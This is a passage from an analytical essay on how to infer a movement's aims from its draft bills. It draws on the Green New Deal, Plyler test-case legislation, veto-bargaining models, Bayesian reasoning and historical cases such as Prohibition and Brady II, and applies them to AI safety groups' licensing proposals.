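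The Green New Deal resolution is a well-known example. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, presented it on 7 February 2019. It called for a rapid shift to carbon-free energy, along with guaranteed jobs, health care and housing. It was a House resolution, not a bill, so it would not have become law even if the House had adopted it. Its sponsors could state very large goals without deciding which agency would pursue them or who would pay.

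Even so, the resolution was partly a compromise. *Early Version of Ocasio-Cortez Green New Deal Touts Clean Power* (Natter and Dmitrieva, 2019) reported that the draft did not explicitly include the ban on fossil fuels that some supporters wanted. The final text did not mention nuclear power. Several Democratic presidential candidates endorsed the plan, which might have been harder for them if the text had settled these disputes.

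A fact sheet from Ocasio-Cortez's office went further. E&E News' *‘Green New Deal’ doc phased out nuclear — until it didn’t* reported that it ruled out new nuclear plants, though staff removed that passage within hours. The fact sheet also offered economic security to people "unable or unwilling to work" and included a line, quoted by PolitiFact, expressing uncertainty about getting rid of "farting cows and airplanes". The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2019) noted that the candidates had not endorsed these additions. But more than a dozen news outlets reported policies that appeared in the fact sheet but not the resolution, according to a Washington Post count cited by PolitiFact. President Trump tweeted that the plan would eliminate planes, cars and cows. A document from one congressional office was thus taken to represent the views of everyone who had backed the resolution.

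Opponents can use a messaging text too. In March 2019 Mitch McConnell, the Senate's Republican leader, who opposed the plan, forced a procedural vote on the Senate's version. Nobody voted in favour, 57 senators voted against, and the other 43, all from the Democratic side, voted "present" in protest. The vote therefore gave little indication of how many of them supported the plan.

A text that cannot pass lets its drafters be frank about their ideals, but it also lets them promise things they would not do. In December 2015, Senate Republicans passed a bill to repeal much of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, knowing that President Obama would veto it. In July 2017, with a Republican president ready to sign, a very similar measure failed by 45 votes to 55. Seven Republicans voted against it, six of whom had voted for the earlier bill. A messaging bill is good evidence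 of what its sponsors want their supporters to think they believe, but weaker evidence of what they would enact if they could.

### Test-case bills

A test-case bill is written to be challenged in court so that a legal precedent can be changed. Federal courts rule only on real disputes, so a group that wants to overturn a Supreme Court ruling needs a law that conflicts with it and an opponent who will sue. Lower courts have to follow the existing precedent and will normally block the law. The state can then appeal, and if the Supreme Court takes the case, it may reverse its earlier decision. Abortion opponents used this method for decades.

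The Heritage Foundation is openly promoting state legislation meant to provoke a legal challenge to *Plyler v. Doe*, the 1982 Supreme Court decision that prevents states from denying children free schooling because of their immigration status. In 2024 it urged states to charge tuition to unaccompanied migrant children and to children whose parents are undocumented. Chalkbeat's *Think tank with ties to Trump lays out plan to deny free* (2024) quoted the foundation's reasoning that such a law "would draw a lawsuit from the Left", which would probably lead the Court to reconsider *Plyler*. The foundation also wanted schools to record pupils' immigration status so that states could calculate the cost of educating them, according to Education Week (2025).

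The Heritage Foundation followed with model state legislation in February 2026 (Allen, 2026, *Heritage Says States Should Charge Tuition to Illegal Alien Children*). The legislation appeared in a report by Lora Ries, who runs the foundation's border security centre. The report's title, *Every State Should Challenge Plyler v. Doe*, makes the aim clear. None of the state proposals had taken effect by then, according to Education Week (2026), which mentions bills or other measures in Ohio, New Jersey and Tennessee.

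In this case the drafters ask for less than they want. A tuition law would apply in one state, whereas a decision overturning *Plyler* would free every state to charge undocumented children tuition or turn them away. A bill that only collected data would look like an accounting measure to anyone who had not read the report. Drafters making an opening bid, by contrast, ask for more than they would settle for.

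It is less clear how often model bills reach the Supreme Court. Yingling and Mallinson's *Courts-First Federalism* argues that states and interest groups increasingly try to change national policy through federal courts instead of Congress. It reports that the Supreme Court granted review to 17% of the ALEC model laws in its sample, compared with about 1% of other cases.

The study's comparison with the Supreme Court's 1% acceptance rate is weaker than it looks. The sample consists of 45 state laws, enacted between 2005 and 2012, that came from ALEC models. Eleven of them led to federal litigation, and the Supreme Court decided two of the resulting cases. Two out of 11 is 18%, the figure in the body of the study, which is close to the 17% in its abstract. Two out of all 45 is about 4%. The 1% is a share of petitions, each a request to hear one case, and the Court accepts about 80 of the 7,000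 to 8,000 it receives a year. The study is therefore comparing laws with petitions. A better comparison would be with other state laws that ended up in federal court.

One of the two cases also fits the theory poorly. Seven of the 11 laws were versions of ALEC's Freedom of Choice in Health Care Act, and all seven states joined a lawsuit against the Affordable Care Act. The Supreme Court decided that lawsuit in *NFIB v. Sebelius* in 2012, but it ruled on the federal law, not ALEC's model. The other case, *Arizona v. United States*, did concern a state immigration law with ALEC language. The Court struck down three of the four provisions in dispute.

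Yingling and Mallinson argue that states have nothing to lose by this method, since a defeat only returns them to where they started. In *Sebelius* the states lost on the main question but still won limits on federal power. The argument seems too optimistic, though. A defeat gives opponents a new precedent, and the decision against Arizona also bound other states that wanted similar laws. The study also does not show that ALEC wrote these models to provoke lawsuits, a question it leaves to later research. Its evidence shows that a model bill can lead to a Supreme Court decision, but a lawsuit alone does not make a bill a test-case bill.

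A group can also bring a test case without drafting anything. Lawyers who wanted to overturn the handgun restrictions in Washington, DC, recruited six sympathetic residents to challenge the existing law, controlled the case from start to finish, and won in the Supreme Court in 2008. A group that relies on a model bill avoids much of the expense of litigation, because the state and its opponents pay for the lawsuit, but it has less control over the arguments.

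### Outward signs

A reader can often guess a draft's purpose from how its authors behave and from a few features of the text.

| Purpose | How the text relates to the aim | Signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Opening bid | Overstates what the author would accept | Invitations to amend, active lobbying, early concessions |
| Reserve plan | States what the author would want in a crisis, or could pass only then | Working detail, regular updates, little lobbying in normal times |
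| Messaging bill | May state an ideal frankly, or promise too much | Sponsors from one party, broad goals, publicity but little negotiation |
| Test-case bill | May understate the goal | Conflict with a known precedent, a severability clause, lawyers ready to defend it |

Sponsors are the easiest sign to check. According to Foster and colleagues, in most Congresses the laws that pass have the support of at least 70% of the minority party's members. A federal bill that only one party could support is therefore more likely to be a message than a serious attempt at legislation. This is not true in a state where one party has a large majority, because a test-case bill, which has to pass somewhere before anyone can challenge it, can pass there without opposition support.

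A severability clause keeps the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down one part. It suggests that the drafters expected a lawsuit, but only weakly, because many drafters include one routinely. It is stronger evidence in a bill that plainly contradicts a Supreme Court decision, especially if the bill also contains findings of fact written for judges.

An invitation to amend suggests that the authors will negotiate, but it does not show how far they would go. An author who wants every word kept may still ask for comments out of politeness or to catch mistakes. Readers learn more if the authors name the provisions they would trade, or publish a milder version after hearing objections. Even then, the authors may have changed their minds about what would work rather than conceded anything.

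Lobbying is harder to fake because it costs money. Federal law requires registered lobbyists to file quarterly reports on the issues and bills they work on, so anyone can check whether a group pressed Congress to act on its draft. A group that pays lobbyists for two years to promote a bill probably wants something like it to pass. A lack of lobbying is more difficult to interpret. The group may be waiting for a crisis, may have wanted only publicity, or may have run out of money.

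These signs can also conflict, since one draft may serve several purposes. A bill can attract donors this year, serve as the starting point for negotiations next year and be kept on file after that. Its sponsors and drafters may disagree about which purpose matters most.

### Explanations after the fact

A group can, however, claim any of these purposes after a draft has embarrassed it. For example, a group that wanted a harsh provision can call it an opening bid once critics notice it. If readers always accept such explanations, no draft can count as evidence of what its authors want.

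The Green New Deal fact sheet shows why readers are suspicious. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff, Saikat Chakrabarti, called it a "bad copy" and told people to read the resolution, "the actual thing introduced", according to the Washington Examiner. Staff later said that it was incomplete and that they had published it by accident, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that they had both posted it online and sent it to reporters. An adviser falsely told Fox News that the document was doctored and had not come from the office. FreedomWorks, a conservative group, asked which of its policies were mistakes. That was a fair question for the office, though the answer would not have bound the resolution's other supporters.

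The Treasury's first proposal for the bank rescue, in September 2008, was three pages long and barred any court or agency from reviewing the Treasury secretary's decisions. When senators objected, Secretary Henry Paulson replied that it would have been presumptuous to write an oversight mechanism for Congress. This explains why the proposal contained no mechanism, but not why it ruled out review. Paulson did accept a law with an oversight panel, so the ban may have been an opening bid, or he may have wanted it and given way under pressure.

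Statements made before the criticism are better evidence. Biden predicted a compromise within a week of announcing the infrastructure plan, and the Heritage Foundation explained its legal strategy when it first asked states to act. Swagel's account of the Treasury's reserve plan appeared after the crisis, but it describes a memo that officials circulated months before they needed it.

The lack of an early statement of purpose is more damaging in some cases than in others. A negotiator who announces that a demand is inflated loses much of the benefit of inflating it, so there may be no public record that a draft was an opening bid, even when it was. Sponsors of a messaging bill seldom admit that it is for show. States that expect to defend a law in court have reason to be careful about calling it a challenge to precedent, even if their allies are not. Drafters of a reserve plan, by contrast,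 lose almost nothing by saying that it is for emergencies. If they say so only after critics have attacked the draft, readers have more reason to doubt them. For the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, the date of the statement of purpose therefore matters as well as its wording.

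## What a draft can show about its authors' aims

Readers can disagree about an author's aim even when the author explains a draft honestly, because "aim" has several meanings. An imaginary group that campaigns against road deaths could have four kinds of aim. Its end, the result it wants for its own sake, is fewer deaths. Its preferred means, the policy it thinks would work best, is a device in every car that stops drivers from speeding. Its demand, what it asks for in public, is that device plus a 20 mph limit in every town. Its acceptable compromise, the least it would take in return for ending the campaign, is the device in new lorries only.

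A model bill is always a demand. It may also be its authors' preferred means, but readers can rarely tell from the text alone. Ends are easier to establish but less useful to know, since the road group's opponents also want fewer deaths. Most disputes about drafts, including the one over the AI safety bills, are about preferred means, or whether the authors would impose these rules if nobody could stop them.

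An argument about a group's aims goes wrong when the meaning of "aim" shifts partway through, a mistake logicians call equivocation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a familiar example: death is the end of life, and happiness is the end of life, so death is happiness. "End" first means a finish and then a purpose. Someone could make the same mistake about a model bill by arguing that a group's aims are what it would do with complete power, that its aim this year is a bill with prison terms, and that with complete power it would therefore send people to prison. "Aims" first refers to the means the group prefers and then to what it demands. The conclusion may still be true, but it needs evidence that the group prefers what it demands.

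Critics of a movement often want to show that it has a settled goal, meaning one that is stable over time, shared across the movement's organisations and not negotiable. A single draft is poor evidence on all three counts, because it has one date, one author and usually no list of the provisions the author would give up. A goal can also be sincere without being settled. A group may believe in licensing when it publishes its bill, then abandon the idea a year later after seeing how licensing works in another country.

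### Category mistakes and weak inferences

One could object that reading a draft as a goal is a category mistake, a deeper error than a bad guess. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the term. In *Descartes' myth*, Ryle (1949) describes a visitor to Oxford or Cambridge who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the University is. The visitor assumes that the University is another institution alongside the colleges, when it is the way they all fit together. A child makes the same mistake by watching a division's battalions, batteries and squadrons march past and then asking when the division will appear.

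Ryle also offers a test. If two terms belong to the same category, people can sensibly join them with "and". A shopper can buy a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove, but not a left-hand glove, a right-hand glove and a pair of gloves.

Philosophers have not agreed on an exact definition of a category mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* instead gives typical examples, such as "The number two is blue". That sentence is odd in a different way from "2 + 2 = 5", which is merely false. Ryle thought such sentences were meaningless, and most philosophers in the 1940s and 1950s agreed. W. V. Quine dismissed this view as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences".

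The claim that the Center for AI Policy wants a licensing law makes sense, and evidence could show it to be true or false. Reading a draft as a goal would be a category mistake only if the reader were confused about what kind of thing a draft or a movement is.

Critics usually treat a draft as evidence of a person's or group's goal, not as the goal itself, just as a doctor treats a high temperature as evidence of an infection.

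Ryle's University example is closer to the mistake people can make here. Someone who knows what each AI safety organisation wants but still asks what the movement itself wants may be treating the movement as one more organisation. "The Center for AI Policy, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the AI safety movement each published a bill" fails Ryle's test in the same way as his example of the gloves. "The movement wants licensing" is fine, however, if it is shorthand for "most of its organisations want licensing", which a survey could check.

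Some drafts have almost no connection with their authors' wishes. If a law professor asks students to write a bill banning bicycles, the students' bills are not evidence that they want a ban. The claim that a student wants to ban bicycles is still meaningful and could be true, but a reader who infers it from the coursework makes a factual mistake about why the student wrote the bill.

Background assumptions affect which mistakes look absurd. The encyclopedia notes that "The priest is pregnant" sounds odd only to people who assume that all priests are men. Similarly, someone who assumes that every model bill is a bargaining document may find it absurd to read one as a statement of what its backers want, but that reading will seem normal to someone who knows ALEC's asbestos bill, which its backers plainly wanted to pass.

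More evidence can strengthen a weak inference but cannot correct a category mistake. Critics who have drawn a weak inference from a draft can look for lobbying records, later drafts or the authors' private letters. More documents would not help a visitor who has seen a university's colleges and libraries and still expects to find a separate building called the University.

### How authors with different ideals write the same bill

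Suppose readers can place every possible law on a scale of strictness from 0 (no regulation) to 10 (a complete ban). Each author has an ideal point on the scale. The table shows four authors and the bills they write.

| Author | Ideal | What the author expects | Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere author | 9 | Nothing in particular | 9 |
| Bargainer | 6 | A counter-offer of 3, then a split down the middle | 9 |
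| Moderate author facing one vote | 7 | Legislators will accept at most 7 | 7 |
| Extreme author facing one vote | 10 | Legislators will accept at most 7 | 7 |

The sincere author drafts what it wants. Suppose the bargainer wants 6, expects the other side to offer 3, and expects the two to meet halfway. It will draft 9, because (9 + 3) / 2 = 6. In general, the bargainer's draft is twice its ideal minus the expected counter-offer. With the same ideal of 6, it would draft 10 if it expected an offer of 2, and 8 if it expected 4. The bargainer's text therefore depends partly on a guess about its opponents.

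Bargainers with different ideals can also write the same draft at the top of the scale. A bargainer with an ideal of 8 would need a draft of 13 to end up at 8, so it drafts 10, the maximum, and settles for 6.5. Every other bargainer with an ideal above 6.5 does the same.

The bargaining rule is crude, since opponents who expect exaggeration may answer with 0 instead of 3. But a reader can still tell from a draft of 9 which side its author is on, though not how far the author would go. In the example, the author's ideal could be 9 or 6, and either is much stricter than what the opponents who offer 3 want.

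The last two authors in the table face a take-it-or-leave-it vote. The theory comes from the economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal, who studied local votes on public spending, such as school budgets, in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). An official, the "agenda setter", proposes a budget. If voters reject it, spending falls back to a level fixed by law. The setter can get voters to approve more spending than they would like because the fallback level is worse for them.

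Their setter wanted the largest budget that would pass. Later work, including *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020), gives the setter an ideal point. A voter accepts a proposal only if it is at least as close to the voter's own ideal as the status quo is. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) states this rule for a status quo of 0, where a fully informed voter accepts anything up to twice the voter's ideal.

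In the example, the status quo is 1 and the median legislator's ideal is 4. The median legislator has as many colleagues who want a stricter law as colleagues who want a laxer one. Because the status quo is three points below the median legislator's ideal, the median legislator will accept a bill up to three points above that ideal, at 7. Everyone who wants a stricter law than the median legislator does will also vote for that bill, so a bill at 7 passes and a bill at 8 fails. If the median legislator's ideal is m and the status quo is q, the strictest bill that can pass is 2m − q.

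An author with an ideal of 7 therefore drafts 7, and so does an author who would like a complete ban. An author with an ideal of 5 drafts 5. A draft of 7 shows that the author's ideal is at least 7, while a laxer draft shows the ideal exactly. Critics who read the bills literally would underestimate what the extreme author wanted and overestimate what the bargainer wanted.

The bill also depends on the status quo, even when the author's wishes stay the same. The proposed limit would rise from 7 to 8 if there were no regulation, and would fall to 5 if the law already stood at 3. Romer and Rosenthal found a real case of this in Oregon, where school boards needed voters' approval for budgets above a legal limit. The state calculated each district's limit from a base figure related to its spending in 1916, increased by 6% a year. Two boards with identical wishes and similar voters would have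 reason to propose different budgets because of decisions made decades earlier.

Few people who write model bills have a setter's power. A sponsor can rewrite their text, a committee can amend it, and a rival group can publish its own bill. Rosenthal himself later wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the theory "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process".

The theory also assumes that the setter knows what will pass. Suppose the extreme author thinks the median legislator's ideal is equally likely to be 3 or 4. A bill at 5 would pass in either case. A bill at 7 would pass only if the ideal is 4, and otherwise the law would stay at 1. The average result of drafting 7 would therefore be 4. If the author cares only about the average, it drafts 5, although its ideal is 10. It would go back to 7 if it became more than two-thirds sure that the median legislator's ideal was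 4. Kartik and colleagues show that a proposer who is unsure what will pass may do better by offering a range of options than by offering just one. Under some conditions, the best choice is to let the other side pick anything between the status quo and the proposer's ideal.

In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) found that an agenda setter who can make a new proposal after each vote gets her favourite outcome, whatever the starting point. Their result requires policies that differ in more than one way, because on a single scale no majority would vote to move the law away from the median legislator's ideal. When there are many provisions to trade, an early bill may be a step towards a quite different law.

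### Suspicion can be reasonable and still mislead

Authors choose their texts strategically, so a sensible reader asks why an author chose a particular one. Senators did this in 1919, when they rejected the Treaty of Versailles. According to *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026), critics suspected that Article X, which committed member countries to defend one another, was meant to move authority from Congress to the president. President Woodrow Wilson's refusal to rewrite the treaty made them more suspicious.

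The three economists modelled this kind of distrust. A proposer privately sees several workable policies and offers one of them to a responder, who must approve it. In their main example, a policy worth x to the proposer is worth 2 − x to the responder. The average x is 1, so a policy picked at random would on average benefit both sides equally. But the proposer offers its favourite. With three policies to choose from, the favourite has an average x of about 1.83, which still leaves the responder slightly better off. With four, the average is about 2.08, so a responder who cannot evaluate the proposal should reject it.

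In the next case, the responder has a one-in-four chance of understanding the proposal, and the proposer has eight policies to choose from. The risk of facing an informed responder restrains the proposer, who offers something good for both sides about 84% of the time. Yet a responder who does not understand the proposal accepts it only about 17% of the time. Overall, the two sides agree in 34% of cases.

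The responder's suspicion is rational in this model but wrong about most of the proposals. Likewise, a legislator who rejects a long technical bill because its authors may be hiding something could be acting sensibly without having learned what they want. Ali, Mihm and Siga find that both sides can gain when the responder is more likely to understand the proposal, which gives authors a reason to explain their bills and consult legislators early.

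### How much a draft should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives a more exact way to weigh a draft. Let W mean that a group wants licensing and D that it drafts a licensing bill. Then:

P(W | D) = P(D | W) P(W) / [P(D | W) P(W) + P(D | not W) P(not W)]

Suppose, for illustration, that a group that wants licensing has a 60% chance of drafting a licensing bill, and a group that does not want it has a 10% chance. Suppose also that, before seeing any draft, a reader thinks a group is 50% likely to want licensing. Of 200 such groups, 100 would want licensing, and 60 of those would draft a bill. Of the other 100, 10 would draft one anyway. So 60 of the 70 drafts, or about 86%, would come from groups that want licensing.

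The result depends on what the reader believed at the start. If only 10% of the 200 groups wanted licensing, 12 of those 20 would draft a bill, and so would 18 of the other 180. A group that drafted a bill would then have only a 40% chance of wanting licensing. Two fair-minded readers can therefore draw different conclusions from the same bill if one already thought the group favoured strict regulation.

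How much a draft shows also depends on how often groups draft bills they don't want, which they might do to bargain for something milder or to attract attention. If the chance of this were 0.4 instead of 0.1, the draft in the original example would raise the probability from 50% to only 60%. The effort involved helps keep such drafts rare. A full licensing bill takes lawyers and staff time, so a group that opposes licensing has little reason to write one, while a sentence in a press release takes almost no effort.

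Jorgensen and Shepsle (1994), in *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project*, similarly distinguish statements in Congress that can hurt the speaker from those that carry no consequences. Party leaders have reputations to protect, so what they say about a bill is more reliable than a remark from someone with nothing to lose. But even someone with a lot to lose may mislead if the reward is large enough, especially if they are about to retire.

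None of this separates a settled goal from a provisional one. Suppose that half of the 100 groups that want licensing are settled supporters and half are provisional ones who might change their minds. If both kinds draft a bill with probability 0.6, each produces 30 drafts, so half of the supporters who have drafted a bill are settled, the same share as before. A draft does raise the chance that a group is a settled supporter from 25% to about 43%, but only by lowering the chance that the group doesn't want licensing at all. The chance that it is a provisional supporter rises by the same amount.

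To tell settled supporters from provisional ones, a reader needs evidence that the two kinds would produce at different rates, such as a second draft. Suppose that every group revises its bill a year later, after strong criticism, and that settled supporters keep the licensing provision 90% of the time and provisional supporters 40% of the time. Of the 60 supporters with bills, 27 settled and 12 provisional ones keep the provision, so a group that keeps it has a 69% chance of being settled. Three settled and 18 provisional supporters drop it, so a group that drops it has only a 14% chance of being settled.

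Another reason to give later drafts particular weight comes from Nourse (2012). *A Decision Theory of Statutory Interpretation* proposes that, when reading the history of federal statutes, later decisions about the text trump earlier ones. A model bill has no legal force, but a critic who quotes a provision that the group has since deleted is still describing its past position. The group may privately want the provision and have dropped it only because it was unpopular, but a critic who thinks so needs evidence other than the newer text.

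### From one group to a movement

Even strong evidence about one organisation does not establish the same thing about its movement. Inferring that it does can be an example of the fallacy of composition, which means wrongly assuming that a whole has the properties of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an investigative team whose members are all excellent researchers, but which may still be poor because they cannot work together. The opposite error, the fallacy of division, is to assume that every member of an excellent team is an excellent researcher, when some may be there to do the administration.

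*The Fallacy of Composition* (Finocchiaro, 2015) discusses the sociologist Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy", which holds that a small leadership ends up controlling every large organisation, even a democratic party. The political scientists Robert Dahl and Seymour Martin Lipset criticised the inference from oligarchy within parties to oligarchy in politics as a whole. Leaders who dominate their own parties may still have to compete with one another for votes.

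Michels began with a claim about all organisations, but a critic who reads one group's bill as the movement's goal must also show that most other groups agree. A harsh draft from one group is weak evidence of that, particularly if critics have searched for harsh drafts. Suppose that a movement has 20 organisations and each independently has a 10% chance of publishing a harsh bill. The chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Critics would therefore probably find a harsh bill, even though on average only two of the 20 groups would write one.

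Even if most groups agreed, the movement would still not have a single will. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle made a similar point about legislatures in 1992 with the slogan that Congress is a "they", not an "it". *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?* (Doerfler 2017) sets out the argument. Legislators may vote for the same bill for different or even opposite reasons. One may think it will work, while another hopes it will fail but wants to look active. Legislators may also trade votes, so that a majority passes provisions that most of its members dislike.

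Majority preferences can even form a cycle. For example, three groups might rank a halt to AI development, a licensing law and a disclosure law as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Halt | Licensing | Disclosure |
| B | Licensing | Disclosure | Halt |
| C | Disclosure | Halt | Licensing |

Group C puts licensing last because it thinks licences would protect the largest companies from competition. Two of the three groups prefer a halt to licensing, two prefer licensing to disclosure, and two prefer disclosure to a halt. If the groups vote first on a halt against licensing and then put the winner against disclosure, disclosure wins. If they start with licensing against disclosure, a halt wins. Whoever sets the order decides the result, so neither outcome is simply what the groups as a whole want. Some scholars reply that such cycles are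 rare in real legislatures, but the problem of differing reasons remains without them.

A jointly written text can also hide disagreement. Jorgensen and Shepsle describe two factions that need each other's votes to pass a clean-air law. One insists on unqualified protection of air quality, while the other wants to allow some decline. If they cannot compromise, they may put both provisions in the law and leave the courts to resolve the conflict, or they may agree to leave the subject out. Even if they do compromise, the result may not be what either faction considers ideal.

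Shepsle's argument leaves open the possibility that some groups have intentions. Doerfler points out that a company can intend to settle a lawsuit even if most of its members have never heard of the case, because they have agreed to let its chief lawyer handle such matters. The company's intention depends on this delegation, so its members need not all have the same thought. Doerfler concludes that Congress lacks such delegation, since its members have not agreed to treat the views of a bill's main sponsors as their own. The only intention they reliably share is to enact the text itself.

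The legal scholar Lawrence Solan is more optimistic. Solan thinks legislators can agree on a policy and leave the details to a committee, or even to a lobbyist, whose intentions then count as those of the legislature. Victoria Nourse also defends the idea of collective intent. In *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy*, Nourse argues that groups like Congress make decisions, and that looking for their intent means looking for the meaning of those decisions.

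All three accounts make it hard to attribute one group's bill to a loose movement. Unlike Congress, which has a fixed membership, rules and a final vote, the AI safety movement has no membership list and no procedure for approving a bill, so it normally makes no decision that could be interpreted. A coalition within the movement could still make such a decision, for example by appointing a drafting committee and voting on the result.

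Even without a formal vote, critics could also fairly describe one organisation's bill as what a movement wanted if the movement's most influential people wrote it, its main donors paid for it knowing what it contained, and most of its organisations campaigned for it. The table lists evidence that would support such a claim.

| Evidence | Why it helps | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Other groups asked the author to draft for them | They accepted the author as their agent | They kept the right to reject the text |
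| Groups endorse the disputed provision by name | Their support covers that provision | They signed a general statement without seeing the bill |
| Several groups write the same provision independently | They reached the same view separately | They copied a common template |
| Leaders spend money or political capital on the provision | Their support is costly to fake | Few members accept them as leaders |
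| A funder pays specifically for the bill | The funder probably knew its purpose | The grant covered the group's general costs |
| A survey finds that most members want the provision | It measures opinion directly | The sample leaves out important groups |
| Groups reject a weaker law because it lacks the provision | They will not trade it away | They had other objections to the law |

Interpreting endorsements takes particular care because a bill usually contains many provisions. Jorgensen and Shepsle note that when Congress passes a large package, the vote shows at best that a majority accepted the whole, and seldom whether a majority supports each part. An organisation that endorses a fifty-page bill may want its safety tests and only tolerate its prison terms.

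A draft is less likely to represent other organisations' aims if they publish milder bills or campaign for a law without the disputed provision. Silence is harder to interpret. A group may say nothing about an ally's bill because it agrees, does not want to embarrass the ally, or has not read the bill.

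## Four earlier movements judged by their drafts

Opponents of a movement often claim that a modest bill, or a draft that nobody expects to pass, reveals a much larger plan. Some of these claims are now old enough to check. The Anti-Saloon League, Handgun Control, Inc., the anti-abortion movement and the Heritage Foundation's Project 2025 all faced such a claim, and all left a long public record.

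Such a claim can be right in one respect and wrong in another, so it helps to ask four questions. Did the authors want to go further in the same direction? Did they want to go as far as their opponents said? Did everyone the opponents accused share the aim, or only some? And did the authors get what they wanted? Whether they succeeded doesn't settle the other questions, because a group can sincerely want something for decades and never get it.

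### The Anti-Saloon League

Campaigners founded the Anti-Saloon League in Ohio in 1893. Within a few years it was a powerful national single-issue organisation, according to Ohio State University's *Anti-Saloon League*. For most of its first two decades it worked for local option laws, which let the voters of a town or county decide whether to allow saloons. The Illinois legislature passed one in 1907 after years of League lobbying. By 1910, 40 of the state's 102 counties had gone dry, according to Citizendium's *Anti-Saloon League*.

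A local option law does not itself ban alcohol, and most Illinois counties continued to allow alcohol sales. Brewers and saloon owners still argued that local option was the first step towards banning alcohol everywhere. They could have concluded this without studying the text of the laws, because the Anti-Saloon League's motto was "The Saloon Must Go", according to the Westerville Public Library in Ohio.

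At its twentieth anniversary convention in November 1913, the League announced a campaign for a constitutional amendment. According to Westerville Public Library's *The March to National Prohibition*, more than 4,000 members marched through Washington on 10 December, and the League's superintendent, Purley Baker, handed copies of a draft amendment to two sympathetic legislators on the Capitol steps. Richard Hobson introduced it in the House and Morris Sheppard in the Senate. A year later the draft won a narrow majority in the House, 197 to 190, well short of the two-thirds it needed. Congress approved a revised text in 1917, and the states completed ratification in January 1919.

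The brewers were therefore right about both the direction and the extent of what the League would seek. It is harder to say whether the League had planned a national ban while it lobbied for local option. Ernest Cherrington thought the whole period led up to the ban, but as the League's official historian he had an obvious reason to make two decades of improvisation look like a strategy. In a passage quoted in *The Prohibition Movement is in Effect* (2013), he wrote that twenty years of work had closed with the League "putting into operation the machinery for launching the campaign".

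The political scientist Robinson Woodward-Burns gives a different explanation, that the League's demands grew partly because smaller measures had not worked. Temperance groups won prohibition in many states, especially in the South and West, but the railways kept bringing in liquor from Midwestern breweries and distilleries. The groups asked Congress to stop this trade. Congress passed the Wilson Act in 1890 and the Webb-Kenyon Act in 1913, and the campaigners eventually sought a national amendment as well.

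On either account, a brewer who predicted in 1907 that the League would not stop at the county line would have been right. To fairly accuse the League of hiding a finished plan, the brewer would also have needed evidence that the plan already existed.

Not everyone who helped the League shared its aims. A farmer could vote to close the saloons in one county without voting to close those in Chicago. Even the other temperance organisations differed over method, and the Prohibition Party joined the campaign for the amendment only reluctantly, according to the Westerville library. Some supporters of the amendment expected it to spare beer and light wine, since it banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining them. The Volstead Act of 1919, which the League's lawyer Wayne Wheeler helped draft, set the limit at half of one per cent alcohol.

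The victory lasted less than fourteen years. Westerville Public Library's *Post-Ratification* describes how the League, after years of campaigning for change, suddenly had to defend a law. The states repealed the amendment in 1933.

### Handgun Control, Inc.

Handgun Control, Inc., later renamed the Brady Campaign, was the largest American gun control group of its time. Sarah Brady chaired it in the early 1990s. Her husband James, President Reagan's press secretary, was permanently disabled in 1981 by a gunman who tried to kill the president. *Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act* (Bea and Sayler 1997) traces the bill named after him from its introduction in the Congress of 1987–1988, through a version that the House approved in 1991 and the Senate did not, to President Clinton's signature on 30 November 1993.

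The Brady Act was narrow. It required a background check on anyone buying a handgun from a licensed dealer, with a waiting period of up to five days that would end in 1998, and it didn't cover private sales. The Christian Science Monitor's *NRA Came Close to Backing Brady Bill* (1993) reports that even the National Rifle Association nearly supported it. The newspaper did not expect the association to accept a ban on 19 kinds of assault weapon, since the association did not want to set a precedent by endorsing an outright ban on any weapon.

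Other opponents said that the Brady Act was only a beginning. In *Brady II*, an article for the magazine Gun World, Kopel (1994) mocked the idea that Handgun Control would now "give up, and leave gun owners alone". By then opponents could cite a draft, the *Gun Violence Prevention Act of 1994*, which both sides called Brady II. Senator Howard Metzenbaum and six colleagues had introduced it on 28 February 1994, the day the Brady Act took effect.

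Brady II went much further than the Brady Act. Anyone buying a handgun, even from a friend or relative, would have needed a state licence valid for at most two years. Applicants would have had to be at least 21, pass a fingerprint check, take at least two hours of safety instruction and pass an exam. The seller would have had to register the gun with the state and, unless the buyer faced a threat to life, wait seven days before handing it over. Buyers would normally have been limited to one handgun in 30 days. Anyone with more than 20 firearms or 1,000 rounds of ammunition would have needed a federal "arsenal license", at $300 for three years.

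Handgun Control was open about this programme. Its *Handgun Control Semi-Annual Progress Report* (1992), which survives in an online copy of uncertain origin, advertised an agenda for the next Congress of "the Brady Bill and beyond!" Richard Aborn, the group's president, later wrote an article about its plans. According to a summary by NCJRS, a US government library of crime research, the group intended to replace its incremental approach with a comprehensive one, and its goals were those in Brady II. Authors rarely confirm so plainly that a draft states their aims. Opponents had therefore been right about what the group wanted on licensing and registration.

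Many of them thought the group wanted more than that. *Brady II*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, calls the bill a roadmap and quotes two of the group's leaders. In 1976 Pete Shields, then the group's chair, told the New Yorker that the last step would be to make handgun possession "totally illegal" for almost everyone except the police, security guards, sporting clubs and collectors. In August 1993 Sarah Brady told the New York Times that she favoured "needs-based licensing", which the post treats as the key to any Brady III or IV. *Licensing And Registration* (2000), from the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, relied on the same interview and explained that an honest citizen would have to prove to the local police a need for a gun.

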